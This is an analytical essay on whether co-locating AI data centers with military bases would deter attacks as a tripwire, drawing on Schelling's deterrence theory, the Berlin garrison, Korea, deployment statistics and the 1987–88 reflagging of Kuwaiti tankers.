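# Placing AI data centers on military sites as a tripwire deterrent

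## The argument for a tripwire and the argument against it

Private companies own most AI data centers, but governments increasingly treat the largest ones as strategic assets. One possible way to keep an enemy from destroying them is co-location, which means putting a data center on or directly beside a military installation. An enemy that attacked the data center would then be attacking the state itself, and would have to reckon with its armed forces. Critics reply that a civilian building inside a military fence becomes a military target.

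Both sides can now cite events as evidence. Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and data centers in Russia and Ukraine were also attacked that year. According to Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026), in November the US Army offered private companies leases at nine bases for power plants and data centers.

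### Terms

Compute means the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the data centers that house and power those chips. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe from their phone is using compute in a building that may be hundreds of miles away.

A tripwire is a presence too weak to stop an attack but meant to deter one, because attacking it will probably bring in a stronger power. The military version is a small garrison stationed where an invader would have to fire on it.

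Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening to harm the attacker afterwards, while deterrence by denial does so by making the attack likely to fail. A tripwire deters by punishment because it is by definition too weak to stop the attack itself.

Entanglement is the mixing of civilian with military systems, or of conventional with nuclear ones, so that nobody can attack one without affecting the other. Co-locating an AI data center with a military site entangles them deliberately, and people disagree about whether this makes the data center safer.

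### Why a state would attack a data center

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute in June 2026 that data centers make attractive targets because they are large, immovable and expensive to build, and depend on local power, water and data lines that an enemy can also hit. One strike hurts every bank, ministry and company that keeps its data there. The biggest planned sites concentrate even more value. One campus in Texas is planned at eleven gigawatts, and a single gigawatt could power a city. An attacker can disable the cooling systems, transformers or generators and take a large computing cluster offline without destroying the site, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Repairs may then have to wait for new transformers, and the Foreign Policy Research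 Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* puts their delivery time at more than two years in one passage and more than four in another. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes the usual security as guards against intruders, with no protection from drones or missiles.

Distance still gives data centers some protection, though less against sabotage and cyberattacks. Vogt and Kollars note that most American and Chinese data centers will be inside their own countries' borders, where only the most aggressive attacks could reach them.

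### The tripwire argument

In steps, the argument for co-location runs as follows.

1. A government puts a data center on a military base or right beside one, and the site becomes part of the state.
2. An attack on the data center is therefore an attack on the state, where before it would have been an attack on a company's property.
3. The state must answer an attack on itself.
4. The attacker knows this in advance.
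5. So the attacker holds back.

The argument for a tripwire depends mostly on the claim that the state would have to respond to an attack. A government can announce that a building is part of the nation, but the announcement does not oblige it to go to war over the building. A garrison is hard to abandon because its soldiers die when it is attacked. A data center employs few people for its size, and its destruction is mostly a loss of money and time. Placing it on a base changes this somewhat, because a missile aimed at the server hall may kill soldiers in the barracks next door, and a government that ignores a strike inside its own base invites another. This is probably the best reason to think that locating a data center on a base could deter attacks in a way that a public statement could not.

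Writers mostly imply the comparison with tripwire troops. Several use one or two steps of the argument, but none of them argues outright that a data center on a base would deter an attack the way a garrison does.

Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, comes closest to making the tripwire argument, but with a declaration in place of a site. In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* (March 2026), Harding urged the US government to treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, to leave vague which companies it meant, and to meet the first test of the policy with decisive force. A declaration is easy to make and can cover data centers that will never be near a base, but this also gives an attacker more reason to doubt it. Harding's advice to respond forcefully to the first test seems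 to allow for that doubt.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a milder version. It calls for credible commitments to respond to attacks on AI infrastructure and describes their absence as a significant gap in US strategy. Its examples of a response, economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, are much less frightening than what an attacker would expect after killing a garrison.

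Brookings warns of a related danger, that the United States could take on new commitments to defend the clusters that train advanced AI if they are concentrated abroad and slow to rebuild. A host government that wants American protection might see those commitments as the appeal of hosting the clusters.

In *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Kody McKinley calls data centers the new military bases, meaning that they are a source of influence. McKinley argues that American-backed data centers in the Gulf bind their host countries to American rules on chips, access and audits, and so quietly serve some of the purposes that bases used to serve. This argument does not depend on enemies being afraid to attack the data centers, which McKinley also describes as targets.

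Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects the arguments about MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), a proposed standoff in which rival states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. One recommendation for people who favor that standoff is to build data centers in remote places, away from critical military or civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and carry less risk of escalation. By the same logic, putting data centers on military sites would presumably raise the risk of escalation, which is what a tripwire is meant to do. Delaney also observes that a public American commitment to retaliate would make China more afraid to strike, which is the fourth link in the chain above.

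### The opposing argument

The case against co-location starts from the same fence and reaches the other conclusion.

1. A data center on a base has visible ties to the armed forces, whoever its customers are.
2. The law of armed conflict lets a party to a war attack a military objective and protects civilian objects. Military ties make the site lawful to attack, or at least make it easier for an attacker to call it lawful.
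3. Destroying the site now promises military gains on top of the economic damage, so it is worth more to destroy.
4. Foreign governments and the public condemn the attack less than they would condemn one on a purely civilian business.
5. So an attacker who would have left the site alone has a reason to hit it.

This argument is weak because it infers what a building does from where it stands. Balents (2026) argues in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* that once a facility contributes meaningfully to military activity, running commercial and military work together becomes a liability. But Balents is describing customers who share a building, and a commercial data center could share a base with soldiers without doing any work for them.

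An enemy may not believe that, however, and would have some reason for suspicion. The United States requires its cloud contractors to keep government data inside the country unless the hardware is on Defense Department premises or an official authorizes an exception, as the law and policy site Just Security explained in March 2026. A US base is therefore the only place abroad where a contractor can hold such data without special permission, so an enemy who sees an American company's data center on a base could reasonably guess that it holds government data. A supporting role would not give the data center much protection either. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) expects data centers that train and serve military AI to become plausible targets, and compares this to the Cold War, when target lists included airfields and missile silos as well as the facilities that supported them.

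*Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the unsettled legal question of whether the duty to take feasible precautions would require strict physical separation of civilian data centers from the military. If it does, placing them on military sites is close to the opposite of what the law requires.

In CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, Joseph Farsakh wrote that advisers to Gulf governments were asking whether alignment with Washington had made them safer or made them a target. Farsakh argues that it made them more vulnerable. The advisers were asking about alliances, but the same question applies to placing data centers on military sites.

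Another objection is that co-location would make an agreement limiting AI harder to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities because foreign inspectors would find it much harder to visit a data center on a military site without learning military secrets. A government that expects to sign such an agreement would face this problem even if no one ever attacked the site.

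### The attacker's calculation

Both arguments fit into one inequality. An attack pays if

V > pR + L

The target value, V, is what the attacker expects to gain by destroying the site. The chance of retaliation is p, and R is the harm retaliation would do to the attacker. L is the legal and political penalty for hitting a civilian object. Supporters of co-location want it to raise p, while critics expect it to raise V and lower L.

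The numbers in this table are invented, and serve only to show how the terms trade off.

| | V | p | R | L | Expected cost (pR + L) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before co-location | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 5 | 11 | The attacker holds back |
| After co-location | 14 | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 11 | The attack pays |

Before the move, the attacker expects to lose 0.3 × 20 = 6 from retaliation and 5 from legal and political consequences, a total of 11 against a gain of 10. After the move, the expected loss from retaliation rises to 0.5 × 20 = 10 and the legal and political loss falls to 1. The total is still 11, but the gain is now 14. In this example, co-location raises the chance of retaliation by two thirds, as its supporters hoped, but puts the data center in more danger because the attacker now gains more than it expects to lose.

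Deterring the attack requires p to exceed (V − L)/R. Before the move, that threshold was (10 − 5)/20 = 0.25, and p was 0.3, which exceeded it. After the move, the threshold is (14 − 1)/20 = 0.65, and p is only 0.5. A harsher response could still deter the attack, but with p at 0.5, R would have to exceed 26. Co-location improves deterrence only if the rise in p, multiplied by R, is larger than the rise in V plus the fall in L. Here the rise in p multiplied by R comes to 4, and the other two changes total 8.

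The result depends on the starting values, and much of the disagreement is about those. Harding doubts that an adversary such as Iran or Russia cares about the legal line between civilian industry and combatants. If that is right, and L is set at 1 both before and after the move, the attacker's net gain is 3 in either case and co-location makes no difference. Suppose also that the data center already does important military work and the enemy knows it, so that V is 14 from the start. Co-location then cuts the attacker's net gain from 7 to 3, which weakens the incentive to attack but not enough to deter it. On this arithmetic, the tripwire argument is strongest for data centers that an enemy already regards as military and weakest for ordinary commercial ones that an enemy might otherwise ignore.

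A base may also have air defenses, which add deterrence by denial. If the attack succeeds only with probability q, the gain becomes qV, and in the example after the move the attack is no longer worthwhile once q falls below 11/14, or about 0.79. Defenses that defeat a little more than one attack in five would be enough. Brookings cautions, however, that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defense are expensive and may not reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones. Data centers can also be defended without moving them to a base. FPRI wants the government to designate the most important clusters as "National Compute Nodes" and give them physical defenses comparable to those of strategic ports and air bases.

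Concealment can lower p wherever the data center is built, because a state cannot easily retaliate against an attacker it cannot identify. Delaney lists untraceable forms of sabotage, such as secretly hiring local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage grid connections. Much of that equipment may be outside the base anyway, although the Army's 2026 offer would bring some of the power supply inside, since it rules out proposals for a data center alone.

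A tripwire also deters less when a war is already under way. The term pR should count only the retaliation that the attack adds, beyond what the attacker would suffer anyway. In peacetime, that could be the entire military response. Iran was already under American and Israeli bombardment when it struck the Amazon sites, and a state in that position has much less to fear from crossing a tripwire.

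## The West Berlin garrison and the evidence on tripwire troops

The best-known tripwire is the Western garrison in Cold War Berlin. After the Second World War, the United States, Britain and France kept control of the western half of the city, which lay deep inside Soviet-controlled East Germany. In the 1960s they had about 12,000 soldiers there, about 7,000 of them American. The Soviet Union had an estimated twenty divisions in East Germany, half of them tank divisions, according to *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020), a study from RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military. A division usually has around ten thousand soldiers. During a standoff in October 1961, the Soviets moved 33 tanks into East Berlin, the same number as the United States had in all of West Berlin.

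Nobody expected the garrison to win a battle for the city, yet the Soviet army never attacked it. The American economist Thomas Schelling offered an explanation in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that has shaped the debate since. Schelling asked what so few soldiers could do, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He argued that their deaths would be so public and humiliating that Washington would have to respond. West Berlin was also so small that Western governments could not overlook a partial attack the way they might overlook the loss of a few villages on a long frontier. The political scientists Poast and Reiter quote Schelling's line to dispute it in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough* (2021).

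### The commitment mechanism

In *The Art of Commitment*, the chapter that sets out the theory, Schelling observes that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, whereas some French people doubted that American troops would defend France. A government's threat to fight for its own territory is generally believed, but it has to make a threat to fight for another country believable. Announcing the threat is not enough, because a government may sincerely promise to defend an ally and later decide that the ally's territory is not worth a war, and an enemy can foresee this.

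A garrison is supposed to solve this problem in six steps.

1. The defender puts soldiers where an attacker cannot take what it wants without fighting them.
2. By doing so, the defender gives up the option of staying out. It can no longer watch the attack and then decide, because its own troops are in the fighting from the first hour.
3. The attack kills soldiers, and people at home and governments abroad expect a response.
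4. Doing nothing now costs the defender more than it would have cost without the garrison, and perhaps more than fighting.
5. The attacker foresees this and understands that the decision to have a war is now its own.
6. If the attacker does not want that war, it does not attack.

Schelling compares giving up the option of staying out to burning a bridge. If an army can retreat across a bridge, its enemy may keep advancing in the hope that it will. Once the army has burned the bridge, the enemy has to expect it to fight. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist Chinese leader on Taiwan, did something similar by moving many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Communist mainland. They could not easily have left under fire, so they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them. Chiang had in effect committed the Americans as well as himself.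 A foreign government that hosts American data centers might likewise want to commit the United States to its defense.

The attacker's side of the argument resembles the "last clear chance" doctrine in accident law, which blames a collision on whichever party had the last opportunity to avoid it. When both sides dread the collision, the advantage often goes to the side that has already made itself unable to stop. Schelling's example is protesters who lie down in front of a bulldozer. Their threat becomes fully believable once only the driver can prevent the bloodshed, but it works only if the driver would rather not kill anyone.

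Schelling's point about California also applies to data centers inside the United States. A foreign missile strike on a data center in Texas would almost certainly bring an American response whether or not the building stood on Army land. Moving it onto a base would add little deterrence against that kind of attack, because the threat of retaliation is already believable. A tripwire could add more abroad, where an enemy has reason to wonder whether Washington would fight over a company's property.

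The chapter is also relevant to declarations like those Harding proposes for American companies. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the United States would regard a nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, and would retaliate in full. Schelling thought the announcement made such a response somewhat more likely, because officials would have treated it as policy. But it conflicted with the administration's own doctrine of matching the response to the provocation, and it threatened something a government would do more readily on impulse than after reflection. Schelling argued that a responsible government cannot seem impulsive forever, and does better to get into a position where it cannot help reacting, or where failing to react would do it too much harm.

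### Casualties, reputation and nationalism

The pressure to respond could come from several sources, which writers on tripwires often don't distinguish. The distinction matters here because an attack on a data center would create much more pressure from some sources than from others.

Public anger over the dead is the most obvious source of pressure to retaliate, but the historical record gives little support for relying on it. Poast and Reiter point out that American casualties in Lebanon in the early 1980s and in Somalia in the early 1990s led to withdrawal. By late October 1941, German attacks on two American destroyers had killed 126 Americans, yet President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. Leaders can also stir up public anger or let it fade, so an attacker cannot assume it will follow automatically. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward's *Testing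 Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) calls the belief that such attacks would rally Americans behind escalation largely untested. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, describes their surveys as undermining that belief.

An attack can threaten a government's reputation even if nobody dies. A government that lets an enemy destroy something it has promised to protect gives other enemies a reason to doubt its other promises, and it may fight to avoid that. But because it is weighing future consequences, it can also decide that its reputation is not worth a war. Vague promises make that decision easier. The United States wrote several loopholes into its alliance treaties after 1945, including the right of each member to judge what kind of help is appropriate.

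*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (Slack, 2018), a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, explains tripwire deterrence mainly through nationalism. It argues that a small force commits the defender to respond because people everywhere identify with their nation and its soldiers, and every government knows that this is true of its rivals too. If so, an attacker can judge the likely response by imagining how its own people would react, without understanding the politics of the particular country it is attacking.

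An attack on a remote server hall would provoke little anger, because few people work there. It could still damage the reputation of a government that had publicly promised to defend the site. The effect on nationalism is harder to judge. A military base with a flag over the gate is a much better national symbol than a company's servers, which are probably a poor one, and that symbolism may be the most useful thing a base could add to a data center.

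### When the attacker expects to win first

Poast and Reiter give two reasons to doubt the theory. The soldiers' deaths may not bring in the larger force. And even an attacker that expects the larger force to come may go ahead if it thinks it can first take what it wants and fortify its position. Strategists call this a fait accompli. Once it has succeeded, the defender must either accept the new situation or fight a longer and bloodier war to reverse it. Even a defender that is entirely willing to respond can fail to deter an attacker that misjudges it. Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 all attacked on the gamble that a democracy would accept the result, and all three were wrong.

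Korea provides something close to a before-and-after comparison. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, and put the entire South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin refused. The United States then withdrew most of its troops. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 remained, and in April 1950 Stalin approved an invasion, provided that it was quick. Kim promised a victory within days. After the invasion began in June, Stalin heard that the North Koreans had shot down American bombers. He urged Kim to hurry, because a faster victory would leave less chance of intervention.

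Poast and Reiter conclude that the large force deterred Stalin and the tripwire did not. But withdrawing thousands of soldiers both made an invasion easier and suggested that the United States no longer cared much about South Korea, so it is hard to tell which effect mattered. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017), a working paper on US military deployments, mentions the same invasion as a famous example of what happens when the United States is reluctant to show an interest in an ally. On that reading, South Korea lost its protection because the American commitment looked weak, and the number of troops mattered less.

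The evidence about Stalin tends to support Poast and Reiter. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, described an American defense perimeter that seemed to leave out South Korea. Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen, though many people have blamed it for the war. Stalin would also hardly have insisted on speed if he had been sure the Americans would stay away. But a few hundred military instructors were a much thinner tripwire than the Berlin garrison, so their failure to deter the invasion is weak evidence about what 7,000 combat troops would have done.

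In 1914 Britain had no troops in Belgium, which Germany planned to march through to defeat France before Russia could mobilize. German generals largely assumed that Britain would join the war, but they thought its army would arrive too late to matter. A token British force in Belgium could only have shown that Britain would fight, which they already expected. A force big enough to hold up the march, however, might have spoiled the plan. Alfred von Schlieffen, who first drew up the plan, wrote in 1912 that the march was certain to succeed against the Belgian army alone but would be very difficult if the English army was present. The Belgian chief of staff estimated that the fortress city of Liège, which the Germans had to capture at the outset, needed 60,000 defenders, but it had 25,000.

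Nobody can test what a deployment that never happened would have done, and this argument holds only if Germany's generals mattered more than its civilian leaders, who may have cared more about keeping Britain out. But it does expose a gap in Schelling's reasoning, because the prospect of intervention deters only an attacker who thinks intervention will make a difference.

A fait accompli is easier to achieve against a data center than against a country. North Korea took weeks to overrun most of the South and would then have had to hold it. A missile can wreck a server hall in minutes. The attacker would not have to hold the site afterwards, and reinforcements could not undo the damage.

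### Was there an attack to deter in Berlin?

Schelling had no access to Soviet records. Some have since been opened, and Poast and Reiter use them to argue that the garrison deterred nothing, because Moscow never intended to invade West Berlin, even in the crisis years of 1948–49 and 1958–61. Soviet and East German officials discussed the East German economy, refugees leaving for the West, Western recognition of East Germany, and the possibility of closing the routes into the city, but they did not discuss an invasion, even as a contingency. In June 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said privately that it was not worth pushing the West to the wall.

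This evidence seriously weakens the most famous example of successful tripwire deterrence, but does not quite refute it. Governments seldom plan for things they have already ruled out. If the garrison had made an invasion look obviously foolish since the 1940s, the archives would also contain no invasion plan. The records show that Soviet leaders did not want to invade, but it is hard to tell from them whether those leaders would have wanted to if West Berlin had been undefended.

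The 1961 crisis shows in more detail what influenced Khrushchev. Shortly before a summit in Vienna that June, he told Czechoslovak officials that he was 95 percent sure there would be no war over West Berlin. At the summit, he demanded a treaty by December that would have ended the Western powers' automatic access to the city. On July 25 Kennedy gave a televised speech that called the city a test of Western courage and will, and asked Congress for another $3.2 billion for the armed forces and permission to expand the Army from 875,000 soldiers to about a million. By mid-August Khrushchev had largely stopped questioning the Western presence in the city. He complained to the Italian leader Amintore Fanfani that the United States was barely a governed state, and that anything was possible there, including war.

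On August 13 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. A week later some 1,600 more American soldiers drove through East Germany to join the garrison, far too few to change the balance of forces. Frederick and colleagues judge that this reinforcement, along with plans for a larger buildup in Europe, helped convince Soviet leaders that the United States was committed, although the evidence does not show whether the troops or Kennedy's words did more.

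These events fit the tripwire theory somewhat poorly. Thousands of American soldiers were already in West Berlin when Khrushchev put the risk of war at about one in twenty. He was considering a pressure campaign rather than an invasion, but the garrison alone had evidently not frightened him much. A visible and expensive sign that the president cared seems to have changed his mind.

Besides the garrison, a long-standing public commitment also tied the United States to the city. George and Smoke (1974) trace the firm American commitment to the Soviet blockade of 1948–49, when the Western powers supplied West Berlin by air, and say that the next ten years only strengthened it. By 1961, an American president who abandoned West Berlin would have broken more than a decade of public promises. A data center that moved onto a base last year has no comparable history of commitment.

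### A defense of small forces

Slack disagrees with Poast and Reiter about whether a small force can commit the defender to fight, and argues that scholars have underestimated what a tripwire can do without nuclear weapons behind it. But Slack considers the tripwire credible only if the defender can send larger forces to the ally's territory after the war has started. An attacker that expects those forces to arrive also expects to lose whatever it has seized, so conventional war stops being a promising way to gain territory.

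The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. Poast and Reiter want the forces that can stop an invasion to be in place beforehand, while Slack thinks it is enough that those forces can get there. They differ mainly over whether an attacker will believe it can finish before the forces arrive. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, a mathematical model of deterrence, gives some support to those who want more troops. It finds that the danger of a conventional war accidentally turning nuclear may require larger conventional forces, rather than being enough to deter an attack by itself.

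Slack's version transfers poorly to data centers, because an attacker who only wants to destroy a building has no territory to lose.

Slack also predicts that a determined enemy deterred by a tripwire will stop short of war and pursue the same aim by other means, some of them violent. Berlin fits this well. The Soviet Union and East Germany built a wall, obstructed American convoys on the highway and stopped American officials at the crossing points, all without storming the western sectors, and the garrison prevented none of it. The equivalents for a data center would be cyberattacks and the untraceable sabotage that Delaney lists. A tripwire that fully deterred missile strikes might lead to more of both.

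### What the statistics show

Individual cases can support almost any theory of deterrence, so researchers have also looked for patterns across many countries and decades. Two studies directly examine where American forces are most effective, and they appear to reach opposite conclusions.

Gartzke and Kagotani studied 45 American allies between 1950 and 2001, in the years when each ally had at least one active rival. They measured deterrence failure as the share of an ally's rivals that started a militarized dispute with it in a given year, where a dispute can be anything from a threat of force to a war. They compared this with changes in U.S. spending on military personnel in the ally's own territory and in other countries, giving nearby countries more weight. A 100-point rise in the measure of nearby forces was associated with roughly triple the odds of a dispute, while the same rise in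 the measure of forces on the ally's territory was associated with odds about 9 percent lower.

They explain the result by what an enemy can infer from each deployment. Keeping soldiers in one country costs money that the government could have spent elsewhere, so it shows which ally matters most. Forces offshore or next door could be sent to any of several places, or to none, and an enemy may decide to test where they would go. They think this signal explains more of the result than Schelling's idea that a garrison forces the defender to act. If they are right, a data center on a base deters to the extent that it shows what the government values, and an expensive government commitment to the site might deter as much as the fence does.

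When Gartzke and Kagotani controlled for fixed differences between allies, in effect comparing each ally with itself over time, the result for forces on the ally's territory was no longer statistically significant, though the result for nearby forces remained significant. They defend their main model on the ground that most of these fixed differences were not significant themselves, but the benefit of having troops in the country may partly reflect which countries got them. The measure also tracks how fast spending grew, not how many soldiers were there, so it cannot be used to tell whether a garrison of a few hundred would be enough.

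The RAND study counted forces by type, using records that go back to 1946, and compared them with disputes through 2010. It covered pairs of countries that could realistically have fought each other, matched each year's disputes to the forces present the year before, and excluded forces already in combat. The results were clearest for heavy ground forces, such as tank and artillery units. With about 100,000 of these troops nearby, adjusted for distance, the yearly chance of a serious dispute fell by roughly half from a baseline of about 3 percent. Frederick and colleagues found that light ground forces inside the threatened country were associated with more low-level disputes, and they found little or no evidence that air and naval forces deter.

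| | Gartzke and Kagotani | Frederick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of US forces | Growth in personnel spending | Number of forces, by type |
| Forces on the ally's territory | Fewer disputes | Heavy ground forces: fewer serious disputes, some sign of more minor ones. Light ground forces: more disputes, mainly minor |
| Forces nearby | More disputes | Heavy ground forces: fewer serious disputes and fewer wars |
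| Main weakness | The benefit of forces on the ally's territory is not significant when each ally is compared with itself | Results for forces on the ally's territory depend heavily on West Germany and Japan |

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Gartzke and Kagotani grouped all personnel together and counted both threats and wars as failures. RAND separated tanks from infantry and small incidents from large ones. A garrison could easily provoke harassment at the border and still make war less likely, as roughly happened in Berlin.

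Light infantry in a threatened country is the closest match in the RAND data to a classic tripwire, and it is associated with more disputes. That association comes almost entirely from Japan, which hosted many light American troops and had frequent minor disputes with the Soviet Union and North Korea. Because it rests on one country with unusual geography, it is weak evidence against tripwires elsewhere. The evidence for a benefit from heavy forces inside the ally's borders likewise comes largely from West Germany during the Cold War.

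RAND's evidence of deterrence is generally stronger for forces that are harder to move. One possible reason is that a government shows it means to stay when it sends something it cannot quickly withdraw. By this reasoning, a data center should be a good signal, because it is very hard to move. But a tank brigade can also fight, and the statistics cannot separate the effect of its firepower from the effect of being hard to move. If only the firepower deters, a data center would add no deterrence. Ground-based air defense units, which a base may have, were associated with fewer minor disputes, both inside the country and nearby.

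### Why the numbers can mislead

Governments send troops where they expect trouble, and this selection effect can make a useful garrison look harmful. Suppose ten allies each face a 20 percent chance of attack every year, and ten others face a 2 percent chance. The defender sends troops only to the threatened ten, and the troops cut the risk there to 10 percent. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that allies with garrisons suffer five times as many attacks as allies without them, although the garrisons halved the danger.

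Selection can also bias the results in the other direction, making troops look more effective than they are. A government may send troops mainly to the allies it cares about most, which it would have defended anyway, and enemies leave those allies alone for that reason. Frederick and colleagues tried to correct for selection by estimating how likely each country was to receive American forces, given what is known about it, and adjusting for that likelihood. This corrects only for factors that someone has recorded, which do not include how much a president privately cared about an ally.

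RAND had too few cases to make the same correction for troops that the United States rushed to an ally during a crisis. The United States sent forces to support the threatened country in only 21 of 259 international crises since the Second World War. About two thirds of all crises escalated to serious fighting, compared with just over a quarter of those in which the United States sent forces and none of those in which it sent ground troops. RAND found no sign that Washington chose crises that were more or less dangerous than the rest. But ground troops usually went to places where the United States already had bases and large forces, and those places may have been safer to begin with. The deployments also did not help the threatened countries get better terms.

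Data centers would raise the same difficulty. A government would presumably give military land first to the ones it valued most and that enemies most wanted to destroy. If enemies then attacked those data centers more often than others, that alone would not prove that the bases had drawn the attacks.

### Conditions for a tripwire

A case counts as a success for a tripwire only if the other side wanted to attack, and even in Berlin it is unclear whether the Soviet Union did. With that caution, the theory and the evidence suggest six conditions for a tripwire to succeed.

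1. The attacker cannot get what it wants without hitting the tripwire. If it can achieve the same result by cutting a power line outside the fence, the tripwire is in the wrong place.
2. The attack costs the defender something it will not shrug off, such as the lives of its own people or a promise that it would be humiliating to break.
3. The defender has no respectable excuse for doing nothing. Uncertainty about who attacked, a vague promise or minor damage could each provide one.
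4. The defender is able to do the attacker serious harm in return.
5. The response would still hurt after the attacker has finished. Otherwise the attacker only needs to be quick.
6. The attacker believes all of this beforehand, and still has something to lose. A country already under heavy bombardment may not.

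## Kuwaiti tankers under the US flag, 1987–88: private property given state protection

In 1987 the United States registered eleven Kuwaiti oil tankers under its flag, so that an attack on one would be an attack on an American ship. The tankers kept doing the same commercial work for the same Kuwaiti owner, and no garrison was stationed aboard. In this they resemble a company's data center on a military base more closely than the soldiers in West Berlin do.

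### Why Kuwait wanted the flag

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980. Iraq attacked ships carrying Iranian oil to cut off the money that paid for Iran's war. Iraq exported its own oil by pipeline, so Iran could not do the same. From 1984 Iran instead attacked ships trading with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, because both countries lent Iraq money and let its supplies pass through their ports. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Tanker War* (1988) counts 451 attacks by the two sides through 1987. In the second half of 1986 Iran began to single out ships bound for Kuwait.

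Kuwait asked several powers for protection, and the Soviet Union agreed quickly, while the United States took longer. In March 1987 Kuwait formally asked the United States to reflag six tankers, and the Reagan administration offered to take eleven, adding five that Kuwait had been discussing with Moscow. Kuwait chartered three Soviet tankers anyway. American Diplomacy's *The Limits of Opposition* (2018) describes the US arrangement as the first bulk reflagging in American history.

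A merchant ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, whoever owns it. Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, explained the plan to reflag Kuwaiti tankers to the Senate that June in *U.S. Policy in the Persian Gulf and Kuwaiti Reflagging* (1987). The tankers would have American captains and come under American law, and the Navy would protect them as it did other US-flagged ships. Armacost argued that helping Kuwait resist intimidation would discourage Iran from trying the same thing on other Gulf states and would limit the Soviet military presence in the Gulf. He also said that "it would be foolhardy for Iran to attack American-flag vessels."

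The United States deliberately limited its promise to eleven ships. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger assured Congress in *A Report to the Congress on Security Arrangements in the Persian Gulf* (1987) that protecting them did not commit the United States to defend all neutral shipping. Iran could therefore see which ships were not covered.

In June 1987, American intelligence agencies predicted that Iran would test the US promise of protection. *Deterrence Without Escalation* (Mobley, 2022), which draws on declassified records, reports that they expected Iran to begin with terrorism and attacks on unescorted Kuwaiti ships, including the reflagged ones, and eventually to attack a tanker under escort. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, dismissed this as a worst case, but the agencies turned out to be closer to the truth.

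### Three attacks and three responses

The Navy called its escort mission Operation Earnest Will. The first convoy set out on July 21–22, 1987, and on July 24 the reflagged tanker *Bridgeton* hit a mine. Nobody was hurt, and the *Bridgeton* could keep sailing. Its escorts then fell in behind it, because a huge tanker could survive a second mine better than they could. President Reagan wanted a "calm and steady course," and the United States did not retaliate. Weinberger later wrote that the limited damage and the absence of injuries had favored restraint. American officials had told British diplomats that the mining was not a clear-cut attack by Iran.

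In September, American helicopters attacked the Iranian ship *Iran Ajr* after seeing it lay mines. US forces captured the ship with ten mines still aboard.

Two missile strikes in October 1987 come close to a natural experiment on the effect of the US flag. On October 15 a missile hit the *Sungari*, a tanker owned by a New York company but flying the Liberian flag, at anchor off Kuwait's main oil port. The strike started a fire but seriously injured no one and did no damage to the US-flagged ships nearby, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Missile Strikes U.S.-Owned Tanker in Gulf*. The next day, near the same port, a missile hit the crew's quarters of the *Sea Isle City*, a reflagged Kuwaiti tanker, and wounded at least 18 people, including the American captain, as The Harvard Crimson's *Missile Hits US-Flagged Kuwaiti Tanker* (1987) reported. Iran's president, Ali Khamenei, said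 "The almighty knows better" and would not say who had fired the missile.

On October 19 the United States retaliated for the strike on the *Sea Isle City*. Four American destroyers shelled an Iranian oil platform that the United States said Iran used to watch convoys and stage attacks, and American forces blew up a second platform nearby. In his letter to Congress, Reagan named the attack on the *Sea Isle City* as the provocation and did not mention the *Sungari*. The flag probably explains why Washington retaliated for one strike and not the other, but the comparison is imperfect. Only the strike on the *Sea Isle City* wounded many people, and Washington had just a day to respond to the *Sungari* strike before it happened.

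The United States could have cited the *Sea Isle City*'s location as a reason not to respond. The tanker had finished its escorted voyage and was in Kuwaiti waters, and Secretary of State George Shultz noted that the United States had pledged to protect ships only in international waters. Richer (2024) argues in *No Sense in Military Terms* that Iran therefore had little reason to expect a reprisal. Iran had already fired missiles toward Kuwait in September, and Kuwait had merely expelled five diplomats. Another missile struck the offshore terminal that both tankers had been waiting to use. The United States responded to that strike with a trade embargo, which it also tied to Iran's refusal of a ceasefire.

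On April 14, 1988, a mine tore a 21-foot hole in the American frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* as it returned from escorting a convoy. The explosion injured ten sailors and killed none. Four days later, in Operation Praying Mantis, the Navy attacked two more groups of platforms, destroyed several Iranian vessels, including a frigate, and crippled a second frigate.

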